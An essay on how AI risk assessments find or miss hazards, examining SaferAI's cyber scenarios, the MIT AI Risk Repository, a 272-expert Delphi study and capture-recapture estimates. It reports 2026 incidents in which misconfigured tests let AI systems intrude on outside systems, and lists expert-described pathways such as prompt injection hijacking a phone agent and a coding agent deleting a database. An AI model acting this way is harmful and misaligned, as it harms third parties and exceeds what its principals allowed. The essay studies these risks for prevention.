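None of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios resembles this. Each begins with people who want to attack someone, from a lone amateur to a state's best hackers, and the first factor in the calculation is the number of these people. In the Anthropic cases, nobody meant to attack an outside company. An ordinary test was set up incorrectly, and the AI system then acted as the attacker. The catalogues analysts rely on have the same gap. Jackson and colleagues note that established cybersecurity frameworks, including MITRE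 ATT&CK, focus on human attackers and don't account for AI systems that act on their own.

Once someone has recognised the pathway, it is easy to break down. If a developer runs 50,000 tests a year, one in 1,000 is accidentally connected to the internet, and the model attacks an outside system in one in ten of those, the developer should expect five intrusions a year. These figures are invented, but a security team could estimate real ones from its own records. The team could also see that checking the connection before each test would remove most of the risk. STPA might have led to the same check if the analysts had included the testing environment in their diagram.

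This should count as at most a partial miss. Experts had already suggested AI agents as a new kind of actor, and Murray and colleagues had published the suggestion. They had also designed their method to cover loss of control, although they had not yet modeled it. They noted that the method would need some adaptation for this domain, because there is no baseline without AI for comparison. In terms of factors, pathways and domains, the incidents were a new pathway in a domain already on the list.

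The incidents also don't disprove the forecast. Murray and colleagues said that novel scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk, not that none would occur. The intrusions did limited harm, while SaferAI's estimate for a single kind of ransomware attack is around $100 million a year, so the forecast may well have been right in monetary terms. Choosing one suggestion that came close to happening also overstates the foresight of the experts who made it. A proper score would include all the novel scenarios proposed in 2025, including the AI worms and the attacks on autonomous vehicles.

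The limited harm so far is only partly reassuring. Intrusions at three leading developers in one summer suggest that the early steps of this pathway are not rare, and a few mild cases are little guide to how bad a severe one could be. Ranking scenarios by expected damage over 12 months will tend to delay attention to such a pathway until the damage has grown.

The weak point here was selection, since people had thought of the actor but the analysts set it aside. Jackson and colleagues report a workshop proposal that would help with this. Analysts would record every assumption behind a risk model, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, and review the model when an important assumption failed or someone documented a new kind of attack. That record would include the assumption that novel scenarios are a small part of the risk, and the first of the 2026 disclosures would have been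 a reason to revisit it.

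## Do literature reviews and expert panels add new hazards?

Analysts need a list of hazards to choose from before they can model a risk, and they usually get it from published work or by asking experts. A literature review can add many hazards to a single developer's list, but only ones that someone has already identified. A panel could add hazards that nobody has published, but in the MIT-led study of 272 experts, the largest AI risk panel described here, participants rated a list that the organisers had fixed beforehand.

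### How the AI Risk Repository was built

SaferAI recommends the AI Risk Repository, a public database run from MIT, as a starting point for reviewing known risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) built it by collecting documents that classify AI risks and copying out each risk category as the original document presented it. By March 2026, it had 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

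They searched the databases of papers once, on April 4, 2024. Two people then screened the results using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped after screening 7,945 of 17,288 records, when the software was no longer finding relevant ones.

As a check, the screeners had chosen four key papers that the search ought to find. Three came up, but the fourth was still several thousand places down the queue, apparently because of a bug. They noticed the problem only because they already knew the paper existed. When they switched to a different machine learning model, it was among the first two records.

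| How the documents were found | Number included |
|---|---|
| Database search, April 2024 | 21 |
| References and citations of those documents | 13 |
| Expert suggestions during the original review | 9 |
| Recommendations, May 2024 to March 2025 | 22 of 44 proposed |
| Recommendations, March to December 2025 | 9 of 78 proposed |

People suggested 40 of the 74 documents, almost twice as many as the database search found. Even a literature review therefore depends heavily on which experts the reviewers know.

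Slattery and colleagues classified the entries by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They also sorted the entries into seven domains, such as misinformation, with 24 subdomains. To create the domains, they started with the six areas in the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and revised them until every relevant entry fit. The entries that most often failed to fit concerned safety failures, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers or other failures of governance. The final version has a seventh domain for safety failures, which includes AI systems that have dangerous capabilities or pursue their own goals.

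So a review can add a whole domain to a well-known list. SaferAI suggests starting with both Weidinger's taxonomy and the Repository, but the two are not fully independent, because the Repository's domains developed from Weidinger's.

### What a single source leaves out

The documents covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, ranging from 1 to 20. A developer that relied on any single document would have missed at least 4.

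Reading a few more documents is of limited help because most of them cover the same subjects. More than three-quarters discuss the safety and failures of AI systems. Only 7% discuss multi-agent risks, in which several AI systems interact and cause harm through conflict, collusion or cascading failures. Only two documents discuss the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. If a developer picked five of the 74 documents at random, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one discussed multi-agent risks and a 13% chance that at least one discussed AI welfare.

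The Repository largely solves this problem. A developer that goes through all 24 subdomains can still decide that one doesn't apply to its model, but it can't claim to have been unaware of that risk. It would also have to justify the decision under SaferAI's rule for excluding known risks.

The figures are a poor guide to which risks matter most. A subject that appears in 7% of documents may be neglected, new or unimportant, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Jackson and colleagues point out that many of the 1,725 entries overlap, so there are far fewer distinct hazards. One person coded each entry, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether others would sort the risks the same way.

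### Why a review lags behind new capabilities

Someone who discovers a new hazard will probably write a paper about only that hazard. Slattery and colleagues exclude papers on a single category of risk because they want broad classifications. They also exclude papers about a single industry or location, and papers not written in English. A new hazard therefore enters their review only after somebody includes it in a broader framework and somebody else brings that framework to the team's attention.

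Once a broader framework includes a new hazard, the hazard still has to wait for the next update to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced plans for an update every quarter in 2025. The website's index lists two for that year, in April and December, and Slattery and colleagues now describe a twice-yearly cycle. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the December update added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. If a researcher described a hazard in January and a broader framework included it in September, it might reach the database in December, by which time developers could have released several new models.

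Companies can also overlook a new hazard because it falls under an existing category. Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. One subdomain covers cyberattacks, the development and use of weapons, and mass harm. A company that had studied ransomware might treat that subdomain as covered and never consider an AI system that attacks someone during a test.

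The classification by cause may be more useful for noticing such gaps. Harm that people cause on purpose after deployment makes up 18% of all entries, while harm that an AI system causes unintentionally before deployment makes up 2%. The intrusions that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 fit best in the second group, if testing counts as pre-deployment. An analyst who had noticed how small that group was might have asked what could go wrong during a test. Some groups will be small because they contain few real hazards, but checking them takes little time.

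Incident records could shorten the delay, because an incident can enter a database before anyone has written a taxonomy that includes it. But they can only help with harms that have already begun. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side.

### The study of 272 experts

Experts can report something they saw at work last week, before anything has been published about it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a Delphi study with 272 participants from 37 countries. The organisers ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

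The organisers recruited people through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, professional networks and a public form. They can trace 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated only the subjects they said they knew, except when naming their overall top concerns. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

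For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody would introduce further precautions, and once assuming that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

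Without further precautions, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. No risk fell below 5% in either case. These figures need some caution because $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and according to some published comments, scams or cyberattacks already cost more than that. A "catastrophic" outcome for these risks could therefore be the sum of many ordinary crimes rather than a single disaster.

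### Could participants add a risk?

The study provides little evidence about unlisted hazards because the published procedure has no step for adding one. The organisers took their 24 risks from the Repository, and the same 24 appear in the results. Before the study, six experts tried out the questionnaire while thinking aloud. The organisers changed the definitions of severity in response to the experts' remarks, but report no change to the list of risks.

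They chose the Repository's list partly because they considered it complete and free of overlaps. Slattery and colleagues are more careful, writing that the domains overlap and that new categories will emerge as AI develops. This difference is a little surprising, since Slattery and Saeri worked on both projects. The list may well cover nearly everything in the 74 documents, but this doesn't show that it covers nearly everything that could go wrong.

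Participants could explain their ratings in their own words, and some of them described quite specific pathways:

- A chatbot companion wins the affection of an employee and gradually extracts secrets.
- An AI agent on a phone acts in its owner's name, and a scammer takes control of it through instructions hidden in a message.
- A coding agent deletes an important database while carrying out a task someone gave it. One participant had seen reports of this at a small company and asked what would happen if the database held airline passenger records.

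Like the 2026 intrusions, the last pathway involves an AI system that causes damage while pursuing an assigned task, without anyone intending harm. The organisers shared such comments with the other participants, along with an AI-generated summary. But they did not add them as new items for the panel to rate, so none of these pathways has an estimate.

The published comments may also leave out the most unusual ideas. The organisers printed three to five comments per risk, and one of their criteria was that a comment should reflect a pattern found among several experts. That criterion suits a summary of the panel's views, but someone looking for unlisted hazards would want the comments that only one expert made.

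A hazard on the list can still be left out of the results. The organisers asked about the welfare of AI systems, but their scale mainly measured harm to people and institutions. They decided that the scale didn't suit the question, so they excluded AI welfare from the figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant.

### Starting with a blank page

Some Delphi studies begin with an open-ended question such as "What could go wrong?" Participants write their own answers, the organisers merge the duplicates, and the panel rates the combined list. Such a study can find hazards as well as estimate them. SaferAI's nine-expert cyber panel began much later in the process, with a single attack whose steps the analysts had already laid out.

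A fixed list gives everyone the same questions, so the organisers can compare the risks with one another and repeat the survey in later years. It also limits the workload. In the 272-expert study, each risk required 10 percentages for severity, 14 ratings of how vulnerable and how responsible seven kinds of actor were, and 14 ratings of how vulnerable different industries were. That makes 38 answers per risk, or 912 for someone who rated all 24. Ten more risks from participants could have added 380 answers.

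The organisers could have kept most of these advantages by asking participants an open question before showing them the list. In the fault tree experiments, people who saw an incomplete diagram mostly failed to notice what was missing, and a list of 24 risks might have the same effect. If participants had named their main worries first, the organisers could also have easily tested the claim that the list was exhaustive by counting how many of those worries were not on it.

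Suppose that 30 experts each name six hazards, and merging duplicates reduces the 180 answers to 70 hazards, 25 of which only one person named. In many studies, the organisers would then keep only the hazards that most of the panel considers important. Some of the 25 should be cut because they are far-fetched or based on a misunderstanding of how AI works. But the 25 would also include any hazard that only one specialist knew about.

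### Do independent teams find the same hazards?

If several teams separately examine the same system and produce nearly the same list of hazards, that is some reason to think the list is complete. The European ASSURANCE project, which published its final report in 2002, tried a version of this in the chemical industry by having seven teams each analyse the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed greatly, but the teams that considered probability still agreed fairly well on which accidents mattered most. An analysis based only on consequences could produce a completely different ranking.

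This is better evidence about ranking hazards than about finding them. An ammonia store is also an easy case, since its main danger, a release of toxic gas, is well known. Teams examining a general-purpose AI model would probably agree less, because they would first have to decide which of its many uses to consider.

Researchers can use the agreement between teams to estimate roughly how many hazards all the teams missed. The method is called *capture-recapture*, and biologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

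For hazards, let *A* be the number that the first team finds, *B* the number that the second team finds, and *M* the number that both find. The estimated total is

*A* × *B* / *M*.

Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's hazards. If it has also found two-thirds of all hazards, the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unfound.

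The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true for AI. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 40 are well known from the literature and 60 are obscure. If each team finds 90% of the well-known hazards and 10% of the obscure ones, each finds 42. About 33 of these will be found by both teams, nearly all of them well known. The estimated total is then 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53. Together the teams have found 51 hazards, so they would conclude that they had missed two or three, when they had actually missed 49.

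Shared reading makes a list of hazards look more complete than it is. If teams instead divide the work between them, they will have few hazards in common, and the estimate of the total number of hazards will be too high.

The result also depends on which hazards count as the same. Slattery and colleagues found that authors name risks inconsistently, using one term for several risks or several terms for one. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to government surveillance. In the first example, the two teams had 20 hazards in common, but a strict judge might count only 15 and a lenient one 24.

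| Hazards counted as the same | Found by the two teams together | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 |

Capture-recapture can still warn that hazards have been missed. If two teams with similar backgrounds produce lists that overlap little, many hazards are probably missing from both. Almost identical lists could mean that the teams found nearly everything or only that they read the same papers.

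The existing AI projects don't provide the figures needed for even a rough estimate. Slattery and colleagues showed experts the documents their search had found and asked what was missing. This fills gaps efficiently, but it doesn't show how many of the same documents the experts would have named without help. The 272-expert study can't serve as a second search either, because it took its list from the first one.

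### Who sits on the panel

Recognising a new hazard often requires knowing both what AI can do and how harm happens in a particular field, and few people know both. In the 272-expert study, 84 participants claimed expertise in cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That category ranges from malware to biological weapons, so the number who knew how a pathogen is made may have been much smaller. SaferAI's cyber panel had only nine members, even though cybersecurity has far more specialists than biological weapons.

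The entry requirements of the 272-expert study may have narrowed the range further. They excluded virologists and power station engineers who had never worked on AI risk, even though such people know best how a laboratory or a power grid can fail. Of the 227 participants whose type of organisation is known, only nine worked for frontier AI companies. The rest would usually know little about the companies' unreleased models. About 79% of the participants who gave a region came from North America or Europe.

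Participants also judged their own expertise in each subject. People who specialise in a risk tend to be worried about it, which may be one reason the probabilities were so high. Worry is less of a problem for finding hazards, because worried specialists may search harder and others can check what they find.

Shared reading among experts is harder to avoid. Murray of SaferAI, Chin, Mylius and Jackson all helped write the study and have written their own proposals for managing AI risk, and many of the study's writers also took part as experts. This is not improper in a small field, but it means that a new panel, a new taxonomy and a new risk model may all contain the ideas of the same few dozen people. Inviting another 50 of their colleagues would make the average estimates steadier but would not add much to the list of hazards.

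The obvious remedy is a mixed panel, in which organisers could pair specialists who don't know AI with people who do. For example, a fraud investigator could explain how a bank verifies its customers, and an AI engineer could say which checks a current model would pass. Together they might find a weakness that either would miss alone. Organisers could also set up two panels with different backgrounds and keep them apart until both had written their lists of hazards. That would make capture-recapture somewhat more trustworthy, though both panels would still miss anything that is hard for everyone to see.

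A mixed panel helps only if the organisers keep what its unusual members contribute. One participant in the 272-expert study pointed out that the industry category "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services" includes charities and other civic organisations, which hold sensitive data about vulnerable people. In 2022, a cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed the data of more than 515,000 people, including some separated from their families by war. Most participants probably thought of hotels and restaurants when they read the label, and the panel rated the category among the least vulnerable. The comment is in an appendix, but a reader who saw only the ratings would conclude that the whole category was fairly safe.

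Delphi studies make this kind of loss more likely when the organisers treat agreement as the goal. Some participants changed their ratings after reading other panellists' comments, and some explicitly refused to. People can change a rating because they have learned something, or merely because they are tired of disagreeing with the group. For severity, the organisers sensibly reported the spread of the panel's estimates and did not require a consensus.

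A panel listing hazards could go further and apply SaferAI's rule for published risks to its own members' suggestions, removing one only if there is evidence that it is negligible. Someone with the right expertise can often dismiss a bad idea quickly, which weakens the usual objection that the list would fill up with them. In the example with 30 experts, spending half an hour on each of the 25 hazards that only one expert named would take less than two working days.
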